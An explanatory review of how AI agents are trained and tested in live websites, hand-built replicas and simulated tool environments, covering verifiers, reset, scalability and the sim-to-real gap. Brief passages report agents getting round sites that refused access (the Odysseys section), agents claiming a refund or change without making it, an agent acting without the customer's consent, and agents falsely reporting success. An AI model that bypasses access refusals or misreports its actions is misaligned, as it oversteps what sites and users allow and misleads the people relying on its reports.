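# Simulated web and tool environments for training AI agents: stability, scalability and realism

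## What an agent environment is, and the three things asked of it

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by taking actions and reading the results. Some agents work on websites, where they click, type and scroll. Others work through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Each request an agent sends this way is known as a tool call. The system an agent acts on, such as a shop, a calendar or a code repository, is its environment. Developers need environments to train and test agents. They want an environment to behave the same way each time, to be easy to run in many copies, and to match the real system that the agent will eventually use.

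An agent in training makes many thousands of attempts. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, list cost, safety and privacy as reasons to keep these attempts away from real systems. They add that an attempt on a real system cannot be repeated under the same conditions. Simulations built by hand avoid these problems, but they take a great deal of work and cover only a narrow range of situations.

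### States, actions and rewards

Li and colleagues treat an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model in the theory of trial-and-error learning. The state s is everything the environment stores at a given moment, such as orders, accounts and files. An action a is anything the agent may do there. The transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a turns state s into state s′. After each action, the agent receives an observation, such as a web page or a tool's reply, which usually shows only part of the state. A reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s.

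The agent acts by a policy, written π, which gives the probability of each possible next action in view of everything the agent has done and seen so far. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the only reward is a 1 at the end of a successful attempt, and γ is close to 1, then J(π) is close to the agent's success rate.

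Suppose that a customer of an online shop asks an agent to cancel order 1042 and refund it. The state before and after a correct attempt looks like this:

| Record | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Order 1042 | paid, not shipped | cancelled |
| Refunds on order 1042 | none | $48.00 to the card that paid |
| Jackets in stock | 11 | 12 |
| All other orders | as they were | as they were |

The agent makes the tool call `cancel_order(order_id="1042", refund="original_payment", restock=true)`. The response, which is the agent's observation, reads `{"order_id": "1042", "status": "cancelled", "refunded": 48.00}`. The agent then tells the customer that the refund is on its way.

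A verifier, the procedure that decides whether the agent did the task, now inspects the database. It passes the attempt if order 1042 has the status "cancelled", exactly one refund of $48.00 went to the right card, and no other order changed. An agent that promised the refund without making the call would fail. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) checks websites similarly. When the task is to place an order, its program looks for the order, whatever clicks led to it. For tasks that end in an answer, a verifier can compare the answer with a stored one or have a language model judge it.

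A rollout is one attempt from the starting state to the finish, and a trajectory is the record of that attempt. Before the next rollout, the environment needs a reset, which restores the fixed starting state, in which order 1042 is paid and there are 11 jackets.

Developers use rollouts for training in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they train a model to imitate recorded trajectories, often from a stronger model, and no longer need the environment once they have the recordings. In reinforcement learning, they train the model on its own rollouts to make rewarded behaviour more likely, so the environment has to run throughout. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, one of the methods that Li and colleagues describe, the model attempts the same task several times. The training program scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing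 the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts at the cancellation pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The comparison is fair only if all eight attempts start from the same state. If an outage makes one of the two correct attempts fail, its score turns negative and training discourages the right behaviour.

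### Four ways to answer one call

A live shop would cancel a real order, and it might reply before the cancellation is finished. The sample response in *Cancel an order*, a page of Shopify's developer documentation, consists of a job number, `"done": false` and an empty list of errors. A replica, which is a working imitation on the builder's own machines, would change a row in its own database and return the same response as the shop software it copies. A generated program, which an AI model wrote to imitate the shop, would run a short function that looks up the order, changes its status and sends a reply. A language-model simulator would take the call and the tool's documentation as input and generate the response the real shop would probably have given. It would have no database unless the builder added one.

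These replies may look alike but differ in what can happen next. According to Shopify's documentation for *orderCancel*, cancellation is irreversible, so each live order can be used for only one rollout and cannot be reset. The call fails if the order has a return in progress or a pending payment authorisation, or if the order is paid and the agent asks to restock goods at a location the shop has deactivated. A replica that runs the real shop software would inherit these rules. A generated program has them only if the model that wrote it included them, and a language model may apply them in one rollout but not the next. Timing also matters, because an agent that has practised only with instant confirmations may tell the customer that the money has been refunded while the live job is still running.

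### Measuring stability, scalability and realism

An environment is stable if the same action from the same state gives the same result, now and months later. A developer can measure this by replaying a fixed list of actions after a reset and counting the responses that match those of the first run, ignoring timestamps and similar details. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test on ToolBench, a benchmark built on the 16,464 web APIs that *ToolLLM* (2023) gathered from RapidAPI, a marketplace where developers publish them. Only 44.4% of the calls succeeded. Some failures came from errors in the benchmark's local copy of the documentation, so the failure rate somewhat overstates how much the APIs themselves had decayed. When the researchers disabled 10%, 20% and then 50% of a set of working tools, the agents' scores fell markedly.

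The verifier can also be unstable. ToolBench first used a language model to decide whether each task was solvable, and counted unsolvable tasks as passes. When Guo and colleagues ran one agent three times on the same 200 tasks, the model classified 168, 165 and 151 of them as solvable. When the agent used a different search method, the count fell as low as 116. A change in score is therefore weak evidence that the environment has changed until someone has checked the verifier.

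Scalability depends on how much labour and computing it takes to add another environment, and on how much it takes to run another rollout when thousands already run in parallel. The amount of content in an environment measures neither. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) fills a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products, but it is still a single shop with four types of page, and running more copies of it would not teach an agent to use a calendar. ToolBench is broader, but its rollouts depend on other people's servers.

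Realism is how closely an environment's content, responses and failures match those of the real system. The direct way to measure it is to record real responses, send the same requests to the simulation and compare the results. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) does this with BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that two texts share, and cosine similarity, which compares numerical summaries of their meaning. When the language model GPT-4o used the documentation for a set of APIs to imitate their responses to successful calls, it scored a poor 13.4 out of 100 on BLEU and a middling 63.1 on cosine similarity. Neither measure gives extra weight to the words that matter most, so a reply that refunds $84.00 instead of $48.00 would score very well on both.

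A fair comparison between a simulator and the real tool must also include failed interactions and start both from the same state. *MCP-Persona* (2026) tests its simulation of 14 tools from the office app Lark against 50 real interactions, 25 of which had failed. Its designers point out that a simulator can give a wrong reply because it lacks a particular user's record, even when its logic is correct.

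### The sim-to-real gap

Comparing responses one by one leaves open whether the differences matter to an agent. For that, a developer runs the same agent in both places. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, take over a definition from earlier work on reinforcement learning:

G(π) = ψ_s(π) − ψ_r(π).

Here ψ_s(π) is the score of policy π in simulation and ψ_r(π) its score on the real system, by the same measure. A positive gap means that the simulation flatters the agent. WebShop provides an early worked case, because Yao and colleagues sent agents trained in their simulated shop to Amazon and eBay without further training. For the agent with the highest task score, the figures were:

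| Measure | WebShop | Amazon | Gap | eBay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task score, with partial credit | 62.4 | 65.9 | −3.5 | 62.3 | 0.1 |
| Full success, % | 28.7 | 25 | 3.7 | 21 | 7.7 |

On Amazon, the agent bought products that met more of the customer's wishes on average than on the simulated site, but it met all of them less often. The researchers used only 100 instructions on the real sites, so a success rate of 25% has a standard error of about 4 points, and the gap in full success on either site could be due to chance. People also did worse on eBay (40%) than on Amazon (65%), so part of the agent's drop on eBay may be because the site is harder.

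The gap also depends on the agent. A simple rule that searched for the customer's exact words and bought the first result had a task score of 45.6 in WebShop and 31.7 on eBay, a gap of 13.9 points, while the trained agent had almost no gap.

Liu and colleagues trace the gap to four parts of the environment. An observation gap arises when the agent reads something unlike what it read in training, such as a request with typing errors or in another language. They cite a study of tool calls in which GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5% when the instructions changed from English to Chinese, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in Chinese values where the tool accepted only English ones. An action gap arises when the available tools differ, for example when the real shop has five tools with similar names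 and the simulated one had a single `cancel_order`. A transition gap arises when a real call responds differently from a simulated one, for example by timing out or returning half a reply. A reward gap arises when the simulation's verifier leaves out something that matters in real use, such as the fee for each call or the time the customer waits.

G(π) adds all four into one number, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. For example, a simulated shop with a worse search engine than the real one but an easier checkout might show no gap.

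### The claim of a three-way trade-off

Researchers wanted environments that were both real and repeatable before today's agents existed. In 2017, *World of Bits*, by Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, saved traffic from real websites for offline use so that others could reproduce its tasks "despite the transience of the web". In 2022, WebShop combined real products with a search engine that always returns the same results for the same query. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues ran complete websites on their own machines, which kept the sites fixed. *ToolLLM*, the same year, aimed for scale with thousands of live APIs, and its benchmark soon suffered the failures described above.

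Guo and colleagues concluded from this history in their 2025 paper that existing tool environments "prioritize one or two of stability, scalability, or realness", the last being their word for realism. Large collections of public APIs are unstable because developers update them, their behaviour shifts and connections fail. Collections of hand-picked or hand-made APIs stay small because labour is limited. APIs imitated by a language model are more stable than real ones but respond differently. The researchers present their own system, a model trained on recorded responses from more than 7,000 APIs, as a way to achieve all three.

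Their experiments support part of this. Over 158 queries, agents scored about as well with the trained model as with real APIs, and much lower when GPT-4o simulated the tools. But the researchers had first removed every query that involved an unavailable tool, so the comparison excluded the main weakness of real APIs. They also acknowledge that their simulator does not address connection failures. The result is therefore evidence about realism when everything works, but it provides little evidence about stability or scalability.

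Later papers repeat the claim but differ on language-model simulators. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) says that real systems are hard to access at scale, that hand-built ones are reliable but costly, and that language-model simulators produce inconsistent states. *ToolVerse* (2026) and *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) also criticise these simulators for inconsistency, whereas the 2025 paper had counted stability in their favour. Both views can be right, because a language model may be available every day for years and still show an order as open at step nine of a rollout after it was cancelled at step three.

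*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a more basic challenge. It says that a language-model simulator offers scale and control that real environments cannot, and that training in the simulator can surpass training in real environments. If this is right, a training environment may need less realism than the three-way claim assumes.

All these statements come from papers that introduce a new system and have to explain why the field needed one, so the trade-off is best treated as a hypothesis to test. It may describe only the environments of early 2025, or the three properties may inherently conflict. Guo and colleagues cannot hold the second, stronger view, since they offer a way to combine the properties. The test cases are live websites and real APIs, hand-built replicas and recordings, programs written by AI models, and language models that simulate the system. The 2025 paper's account of existing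 environments barely mentions programs written by AI models, but both *ToolVerse* and *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* use them to get around the trade-off.

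## The case for live websites and real APIs

An agent that practises on the live web uses the real system, so it cannot learn a simulator's errors, and the sim-to-real gap G(π) is zero, at least until the system changes. When the agent cancels an order, it faces every rule the shop applies, including any that the builder of a copy might have missed, and it has to wait for slow jobs to finish.

The web is also far more varied than any existing set of copies. Even *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026), which argues for replicas of websites, says that the "handful of simulated environments" used so far for reinforcement learning fails to capture the web's diversity. Live sites keep changing, too. A shop may show different products on its home page at each visit, so the same clicks can lead to different places. An agent trained on live sites has to read the page, because a memorised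 sequence of clicks will soon stop working.

### WebGym: practice on 127,645 websites

*WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Microsoft, the University of Illinois and Carnegie Mellon University, is the largest open attempt to train agents this way. It merged ten existing collections of web tasks and expanded them into a training set of 292,092 tasks on 127,645 websites. (The task count is from the published version; a different abstract on the conference's website gives nearly 1 million tasks and smaller gains.) One source contributed about 146,000 tasks, almost every one on a different site, while another contributed 128,000 synthetic tasks on only 13 sites. As a result, the 20 most frequent websites account for about half of all tasks.

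The language model GPT-4o wrote a rubric for each task, a list of facts that a successful attempt must establish, arranged in groups. One task asks for an upcoming piano concert in the US or Canada by a prize winner of the Chopin Competition:

| Group | Facts to establish | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A. The concert qualifies | timing, location | 2 |
| B. The pianist | name, competition prize, link to the final performance | 3 |
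| C. The concert | date, city, venue, event page | 4 |

The difficulty of a task is its total number of facts, here nine. If a task has at least two groups of facts, GPT-4o also derives easier tasks from it, one for each smaller combination of groups that includes a group with three or more facts. The concert task yields five: B alone, C alone, A with B, A with C, and B with C. The easier tasks matter because an attempt earns a reward of 1 if it establishes every fact and 0 otherwise. An agent that never establishes all nine facts can still succeed on a task with three and learn from that.

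Nobody outside a company can see its database, so the verifier has to work from what the agent saw. GPT-4o selects the screenshots that contain evidence and checks them against each fact in the rubric. If the source collection has a stored answer, that answer overrides the model's judgement. In one example, the agent had to name the food groups that the Whole30 diet excludes and give the reason for each. It listed the groups correctly but gave only general reasons. GPT-4o passed the attempt when it had only the task description. With the rubric, it failed the attempt, as a human judge did. On 80 attempts that people had also marked, rubrics made all three models tested more accurate as judges, though GPT-4o then rejected more correct attempts.

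### Running many browsers at once

Browsing is slow, and most training time goes into collecting rollouts. A simple system runs a group of browsers in step: each loads its page, the system sends all the screenshots to the agent's model together, and no browser continues until the slowest has finished. Because page load times vary widely, the hardware is overloaded at some moments and idle at others.

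Bai and colleagues let each rollout run at its own pace. A CPU server runs the browsers, and separate GPU machines run the agent's model. The server sends each screenshot to the model as soon as it is ready, and a new rollout starts when an old one ends. The supplement to *WebGym* adds separate queues for opening pages, taking screenshots and carrying out actions. With a single queue, 180 browsers that started together would all have to open their pages before the server took most of the screenshots, so the GPUs would run out of screenshots to process.

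With 128 CPUs and 24 Nvidia H100 GPUs, the system collected 1,800 trajectories, averaging 13.2 steps, in 30 minutes, or one complete rollout per second. With 64 CPUs it took 48.6 minutes, while a system that ran rollouts in lockstep took 264 minutes. Live sites scale well in one respect, because adding a website requires little more than a task description and a rubric from the developer. The running costs come from the browsers, the agent's model and the judge.

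### Gains on websites the agent had never seen

Bai and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a small open model that reads screenshots. They used a very simple form of reinforcement learning in which the model learns to imitate its own successful rollouts and ignores the failed ones. The test had 1,167 tasks, each on a different website, and they removed all of those sites from the training set. Training raised the success rate from 26.2% to 42.9%. GPT-4o, without this training, scored 27.1%, and GPT-5 scored 29.8% on a sample of 300 tasks.

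Several versions of the training show where the gain came from:

| Training | Best success rate on unseen sites, % |
|---|---|
| None | 26.2 |
| Half the subject areas removed, harder tasks favoured | 31.0 |
| All subject areas, harder tasks favoured | 34.5 |
| All subject areas, easy tasks only | 36.9 |
| All subject areas, tasks drawn at random | 38.2 |
| The same, with fewer steps allowed per attempt | 42.9 |

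The second and third rows are the most relevant to the argument for live sites. Removing half the subject areas lowered the score by 3.5 points. The agent still had plenty of new tasks, since about 150,000 remained and it made only some 36,000 attempts, but they were less varied. With 1,167 test tasks, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the drop is suggestive evidence that diversity helps. The largest single improvement came from lowering the step limit, which a developer could do in any environment. The results show that practice on live sites carries over to new ones, but the researchers trained no agent on replicas, so we don't know whether practice on good copies would have done as well.

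### What tests on live sites have found

Live sites also give the most direct measure of what an agent can do. In early 2025, developers reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, a popular benchmark for web agents. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and at least two people judged every attempt. OpenAI's Operator succeeded on 61.3% of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 on 56.3%. The other four agents scored between 28.0% and 30.7%, and the best of them was SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024.

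WebVoyager also runs on live websites, so this drop is not a sim-to-real gap. A benchmark can use the real web and still give misleading results. WebVoyager covers only 15 websites, and its tasks are easy. A very basic agent that searched Google and opened one result solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. WebVoyager's automatic judge also tended to mark tasks as successful when agents wrongly reported success.

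Operator's mistakes are a better argument for live sites. Errors with filters and sorting, such as setting the wrong price range, made up 57.7% of them, and navigation errors another 19.6%. Xue and colleagues point out that a site's design can make the same goal much harder on one site than on another. A replica with a few simple filters would remove much of this difficulty.

Progress since then has been fast. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used live websites to train a model half the size of WebGym's. By the standard automatic evaluation for Online-Mind2Web, the model scored 32.0% at the start, 47.0% after imitating 412 trajectories from a much larger model, and 67.0% after about 54,000 rollouts of its own on live websites. During these rollouts, the share of steps in which the model reasoned about what was blocking it, as judged by characteristic phrases, rose from 14.2% to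 23.7%. *OpAgent* (2026) also describes reinforcement learning on live websites. Its trained model solved 38.1% of the tasks in WebArena, a set of replica websites, in at least one of five attempts.

The best agents now score close to the maximum on Online-Mind2Web. The leaderboard on Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents* lists two agents above 97%. Careerflow carries out the benchmark's official human evaluation for a fee. Princeton researchers report a best score of 42.33% from their own runs on their page *Online Mind2Web*, but they tested general-purpose models from 2025 and have since stopped adding new ones.

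Longer tasks left agents more room to improve in April 2026, when *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) introduced 200 tasks that each span several live websites. The researchers made some tasks by joining related activities from the browsing histories of 248 volunteers, and wrote the others themselves or with a language model. One task is to plan a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums, with a real game at each. A task has 6.1 requirements on average, and a language model checks each one separately. The best agent tested, Claude Opus 4.6, met every requirement in 44.5% of tasks, with rates of 97.8% on the 45 easy tasks and 11.0% on the 109 hard ones.

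Part of the shortfall on hard tasks came from a limit of 100 steps, which Opus reached in 39% of tasks. It completed many more tasks when Jang and colleagues allowed 200 steps. The agents also behaved in ways that a clean simulation would give them no reason to learn. When a site refused access, Opus sometimes looked for an old copy of the page in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. In 23 runs, GPT-5.4 read stock and sizes from a product page's source code after the page failed to display.

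### When the tools stop working

The same openness to the real world makes live environments hard to keep stable. The audit of ToolBench by Guo and colleagues in 2024, mentioned earlier, is the most detailed record of the problem. They had the language model GPT-4 Turbo write a call for each API, sent the calls with ToolBench's own access key, and sorted the replies by keywords:

| Result | Calls | Share, % |
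|---|---|---|
| Success | 7,311 | 44.4 |
| Error caused by ToolBench's local documentation | 4,247 | 25.8 |
| No connection | 2,426 | 14.7 |
| Access not authorised | 1,058 | 6.4 |
| Parameters changed | 591 | 3.6 |
| API not found | 583 | 3.5 |
| Other errors | 248 | 1.5 |

Even if every call that hit a documentation error had otherwise worked, about 30% would still have failed. Some of these failures may be mistakes by GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote the calls without trying them first.

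Published results had decayed as well. ToolLLaMA, a model trained for ToolBench, had a reported pass rate of 57.0% on one group of tasks, compared with 54.5% for GPT-3.5. Both used a search method that lets an agent go back and try another path. When Guo and colleagues repeated the test months later, ToolLLaMA's pass rate was 34.0%, 19 points below GPT-3.5's 53.2%. The benchmark's unreliable automatic judge may explain part of this change.

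In the test described earlier, the researchers disabled up to half of the working tools and used a steadier judge, which separates the effect of the tools from that of the judge. Scores fell when the tools were missing, but barely fell when a virtual server answered in their place. An agent's score on live APIs therefore depends partly on which APIs are working when it is tested.

Website tasks also go out of date. Xue and colleagues drew 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a collection published in 2023, and found that 47% were no longer possible or had recorded solutions that no longer worked.

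### Blocking, resets and real consequences

Many websites try to keep automated visitors out. Some use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from programs, and others refuse visitors who send too many requests. In WebGym, sites blocked a growing share of attempts as training went on. Bai and colleagues had GPT-4o detect these cases and kept a list of sites to avoid in later training. Scalability and stability conflict here because running more rollouts leads more websites to shut the agent out, which changes the training environment.

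Developers can pay to get around this. The official results in *OpenWebRL* rely on a commercial service that runs browsers in the cloud, solves CAPTCHAs and keeps sessions stable. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this raises costs and makes the results harder to reproduce exactly, so they also report success rates that leave out attempts cut short by blocked pages or lost connections. These rates are a fairer measure of the agent, but they don't reflect how often access to the live web fails.

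Because live websites can't be reset, they also undermine the comparison between attempts in Group Relative Policy Optimization. On a live shop, a jacket may be in stock during one attempt and sold out during the next. Yang and colleagues use a version of this method and discard any group in which every attempt earned the same reward. This removes groups in which an outage stopped every attempt, but a group in which it spoiled only one can still pass the filter. WebGym's simpler method is less exposed to the problem because it ignores failed attempts, so an outage wastes a rollout but doesn't give the agent a false training signal.

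An agent training on live websites can take actions, such as purchases, that no training method can undo. If 1% of the 54,000 rollouts in *OpenWebRL* had ended with an order, the agent would have made 540 real purchases. An agent that practised sending messages would send them to real people. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), which proposes replacing live sites with copies, calls real websites "unsafe to explore, hard to reset, and rarely provide verifiable feedback".

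Without access to a site's database, Yang and colleagues needed about 43,200 calls to GPT-4.1 to judge the attempts in a typical training run, which cost roughly $545. They later trained a small model to do the judging instead, and an agent trained with it scored about as well on average.

### Keeping live tasks usable

Supporters of live environments have practical answers to these problems, but each has a drawback. One is to keep replacing tasks, as Xue and colleagues promised to do for *Online-Mind2Web*. The log on its dataset page shows that on 3 November 2025 they replaced 36 tasks that had become invalid or now sat behind a CAPTCHA, and that by 2 January 2026 they had replaced ten more. Three of the six tasks they had updated in April 2025 needed another update in November. They try to keep each new task on the same website as the old one and at a similar length.

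Replacing tasks keeps the benchmark usable, but scores from different dates are no longer exactly comparable. The scores of 61.3% in 2025 and over 97% in 2026 come from lists that differ in at least 46 of 300 tasks. Even if Operator had failed all 46 old tasks and the newer agents had passed all 46 replacements, that would explain only about 15 of the 36 points between them, so most of the progress is real. But the changed tasks alone could explain a difference of a few points between two agents tested months apart.

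Some benchmarks try to prevent tasks from expiring. Navi-Bench, which the company Yutori released in 2025, generates each task and its success criteria from the current date and the state of the website, as Jang and colleagues describe. A request to find a table for next Friday therefore stays possible, but agents tested in different weeks get slightly different tasks. AssistantBench instead uses only questions whose answers do not change. Xue and colleagues call this a reasonable compromise, but it rules out tasks that need current information and tasks that require an action rather than an answer.

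Another defence is to exclude unsuitable sites and tasks in advance. Online-Mind2Web leaves out sites with strong protection against bots. Yang and colleagues reduced WebGym's 292,000 tasks to about 2,200 for reinforcement learning, removing rarely visited and unstable websites, near-duplicates, derived subtasks and tasks that overlapped with their tests. The remaining tasks were enough to train a strong agent. But filtering removes some of the variety and difficulty that justify using the live web, and the resulting scores apply mainly to popular sites that tolerate automated visitors. Cost, privacy and legal constraints still prevent some developers from running all of Online-Mind2Web, according to its maintainers at OSU NLP. Their *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard* publishes results for each task so that others can compare agents on a subset.

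The usual protection against real side effects is to avoid tasks that cause any. Jang and colleagues designed *Odysseys* around browsing, searching and comparing, with some low-impact actions such as putting items in a cart. They also screened the volunteers' activities for login requirements. This makes the benchmark safe to run on real websites, but an agent could score 100% without completing a purchase or submitting a form. The benchmark also leaves out much of what people would want an agent to do, such as paying a bill, changing a booking or cancelling an order.

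## The case for hand-built replicas and recordings

In a replica of an online shop, an agent can cancel the same order ten thousand times without affecting a real customer. A reset restores the order and the stock after each attempt. Replicas therefore suit the irreversible tasks that live benchmarks leave out.

Exact resets also let every attempt at a task start from the same state, which Group Relative Policy Optimization needs to compare them. Because the builder owns the database, the verifier can check it directly instead of having to rely on screenshots, as WebGym's verifier does.

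Tests also benefit from a fixed copy. *WebChoreArena* (2025) gives agents tedious jobs, such as collecting large amounts of information from web pages. It uses replicas because product listings and review counts on live sites change so often that a stored answer would soon be wrong. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) provides ten websites and 1,800 tasks in which the same actions always have the same result, but two runs of one agent may still differ because its model chooses its output partly at random.

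### WebArena: real software with copied data

Zhou and colleagues sorted about 200 examples from their own browser histories into types and picked the four most prominent: shopping, forums, software collaboration and content management. For each type, they installed open-source software of the kind that real sites use and filled it with data, mostly from real sites. They also added reference sites and simple tools, including a map.

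| Site | Software | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | Adobe Magento | about 90,000 products in over 300 categories |
| Forum | Postmill | 127,390 posts in 95 communities from Reddit |
| Code hosting | GitLab | 300 repositories, over 1,000 contributors |
| Shop administration | Magento's admin portal | Magento's sample data |
| Map | OpenStreetMap | the north-eastern United States |
| Encyclopedia | Kiwix | English Wikipedia as of May 2023 |

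The agent starts out logged in to an account with an existing history. On the shopping site, for example, the account's owner has placed more than 35 orders in two years. Each site comes as a Docker image, a package that holds the site's code, its database and the other software it needs. A running copy of an image is called a container. To reset a site, the developer deletes its container and starts a new one from the same image, which takes between a few seconds and a minute.

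The 812 tasks come from 241 templates. One template is "create a {{site1}} account identical to my {{site2}} one", and filling in different sites gives different tasks. For questions, the verifier requires an exact match with a stored answer, looks for certain words, or uses GPT-4 to judge whether the agent's answer means the same as the stored one. Zhou and colleagues checked 40 of GPT-4's judgements by hand and agreed with 39.

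For tasks that change something, the verifier runs a short program. Suppose the agent has to ask on the forum whether one needs a car in New York. The program finds the user's latest post, checks that its address belongs to the "nyc" community, and looks for the words "a car in NYC" in the text. It doesn't check anything else on the forum, so an agent that posted the question in the wrong community and then in the right one would pass.

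Some tasks are impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop doesn't publish, and the agent should answer "N/A". Including these tasks made the first results sensitive to the wording of the instructions. When GPT-4 was told to stop if a task seemed impossible, it gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks and succeeded on 11.7% of all tasks. Without that instruction it succeeded on 14.4%, the best score in the 2023 paper. Five computer science students succeeded on 78.2% of a sample of the tasks, and half of their failures came from misreading the task or completing only part of it.

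### REAL: imitations of well-known sites

Amazon, Airbnb and Uber do not publish their software, so nobody else can install it. *REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues, 2025) imitates 11 such sites with code written from scratch, including Omnizon (Amazon), Staynb (Airbnb) and UDriver (Uber). The imitations have fixed prices, stock levels and messages, and a locked clock, so a request for a flight next Friday always refers to the same date. They have no CAPTCHAs, and the agent starts logged in.

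Each site keeps its state in local storage, a small store that the browser reserves for a website. Agents in separate browsers therefore can't interfere with one another, and opening the address `/clear` resets the site. For tasks that require an action, the verifier compares the initial and final contents of the store, and the agent passes only if the changes satisfy every condition set for the task. For questions, a language model grades the answer against a rubric. Some tasks require both an action and an answer, such as buying an item and then reporting the total price.

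A builder who controls the site can also produce failures on demand. On UDriver, setting `error_finding_driver=true` makes the search for a driver fail, and another setting delays it. So a researcher can repeat the same failure for every agent, which no live site allows.

The weakness of this approach is that the site has only the rules its builders wrote. WebArena's shop inherits Magento's rules for carts and orders, while Omnizon has only those that Garg and colleagues thought to include. Checking the stored state is also unreliable, because a program that requires exact values can fail an agent for a harmless difference. The experiments in *WAREX* (2025) use REAL's language-model judge, on the grounds that it is more accurate than the programmed check of local storage.

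### The best scores so far

*cotomi Act* (Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues, May 2026) reported a score of 75.7% on all 812 WebArena tasks. The top score on Steel's WebArena leaderboard, as updated on 27 May 2026, was 74.3%. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark with more sites, is harder. Two agents tied for its best score of 62.3% in November 2026.

| Benchmark | Who did the tasks | Success, % | Date |
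|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, 812 tasks | GPT-4 | 14.4 | 2023 |
| WebArena, 812 tasks | cotomi Act | 75.7 | May 2026 |
| WebArena, 179-task sample | People | 78.2 | 2023 |
| WebArena, 179-task sample | cotomi Act | 80.4 | May 2026 |
| REAL, 112 tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.1 | 2025 |
| REAL, 112 tasks | People, 3 minutes per task | 96.4 | 2025 |
| WebArena-Pro, 300 tasks | Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol; Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.3 | Nov. 2026 |

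Cotomi Act's lead over people is four tasks out of 179, which could be due to chance. The systems also worked under different conditions. Several competitors received hints about the layout of particular sites, whereas cotomi Act received only clarifications about the format of answers. Three people also checked every automatic verdict on cotomi Act by hand, because WebArena's verifier had wrongly passed some attempts and wrongly failed others, even though its websites are fixed.

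REAL's current best score is harder to establish. Stanford AIMS Lab's *REAL*, a database of results, ranked Claude Sonnet 4.5 first in July 2026, at 74.7%. But it lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking twice, at 71.8% and 41.1%. The database covers 233 tasks, about twice as many as the original benchmark, and AGI Inc, the company behind REAL, now distributes two versions of the task set. The entries probably come from different tasks, so the 74.7% can't be compared with the 41.1% from 2025 to measure progress.

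The same agent can score very differently on two replica benchmarks. OpenAI's computer-using agent scored 58.1% on WebArena but 7.1% on REAL, where the older GPT-4o scored 14.3% with REAL's own basic agent. A gap that large suggests that OpenAI's agent worked badly with REAL's test set-up, more than that it lacked ability.

### Tools backed by a database

An agent that uses tools doesn't need web pages, so the environment can be smaller. Four benchmarks, *AppWorld* (2024), *ToolSandbox* (2024), *τ-bench* (2024) and *τ²-bench* (2025), share one basic design. The builder writes a database and a set of functions that read or change it. The agent sees the functions' names and descriptions and calls the functions it needs. Afterwards, a verifier compares the changes to the database with the expected changes.

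In an airline example in the style of *τ-bench*, reservation K7Q2 includes one checked bag, and the airline charges $50 for each additional one. The agent's written policy requires it to get the customer's consent before changing a booking. The customer asks to add a second bag and pay with the card on file. The correct call is `update_bags(reservation_id="K7Q2", total_bags=2, payment_id="card_4417")`. The function checks that the reservation exists and that the card belongs to this customer, calculates the price as (2 − 1) × $50, and changes the records.

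The verifier grades the attempt by loading a fresh copy of the database, making the expected call there, and comparing the result with the database the agent left behind.

| What the agent did | Bags | Charge | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got consent, then made the call | 2 | $50 | pass |
| Read three other records first, then did the same | 2 | $50 | pass |
| Promised the bag but made no call | 1 | none | fail |
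| Entered three bags | 3 | $100 | fail |
| Made the right call without asking for consent | 2 | $50 | pass |

The method's strength is that it accepts any route to the right outcome, as the second row shows. But it misses policy violations that leave no trace in the database, such as the agent's breach of the airline's policy in the last row. Requests that the agent should refuse pose a similar problem. The correct final state is the same as the starting state, so an agent that does nothing will match it. *τ-bench* also checks that the agent's messages contain certain required facts, which catches some of these cases.

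Exact resets allow *τ-bench* to measure reliability as well as average success. Its measure, written pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at the same task. If an agent succeeded c times in n attempts, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With six successes in eight attempts, pass^1 is 0.75, but pass^2 is 15/28, or about 0.54. GPT-4o solved fewer than half of the benchmark's tasks on average in 2024, and its pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%. A company that serves thousands of customers with the same request would care about the second figure. On a live system, some of these failures could be the system's fault.

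*AppWorld* has nine everyday apps with 457 APIs and a database filled with the messages, payments and purchases of about 100 fictional people. The agent writes code to call the APIs. Each task has its own tests, which check for the required changes and for unwanted ones, such as a payment to the wrong friend.

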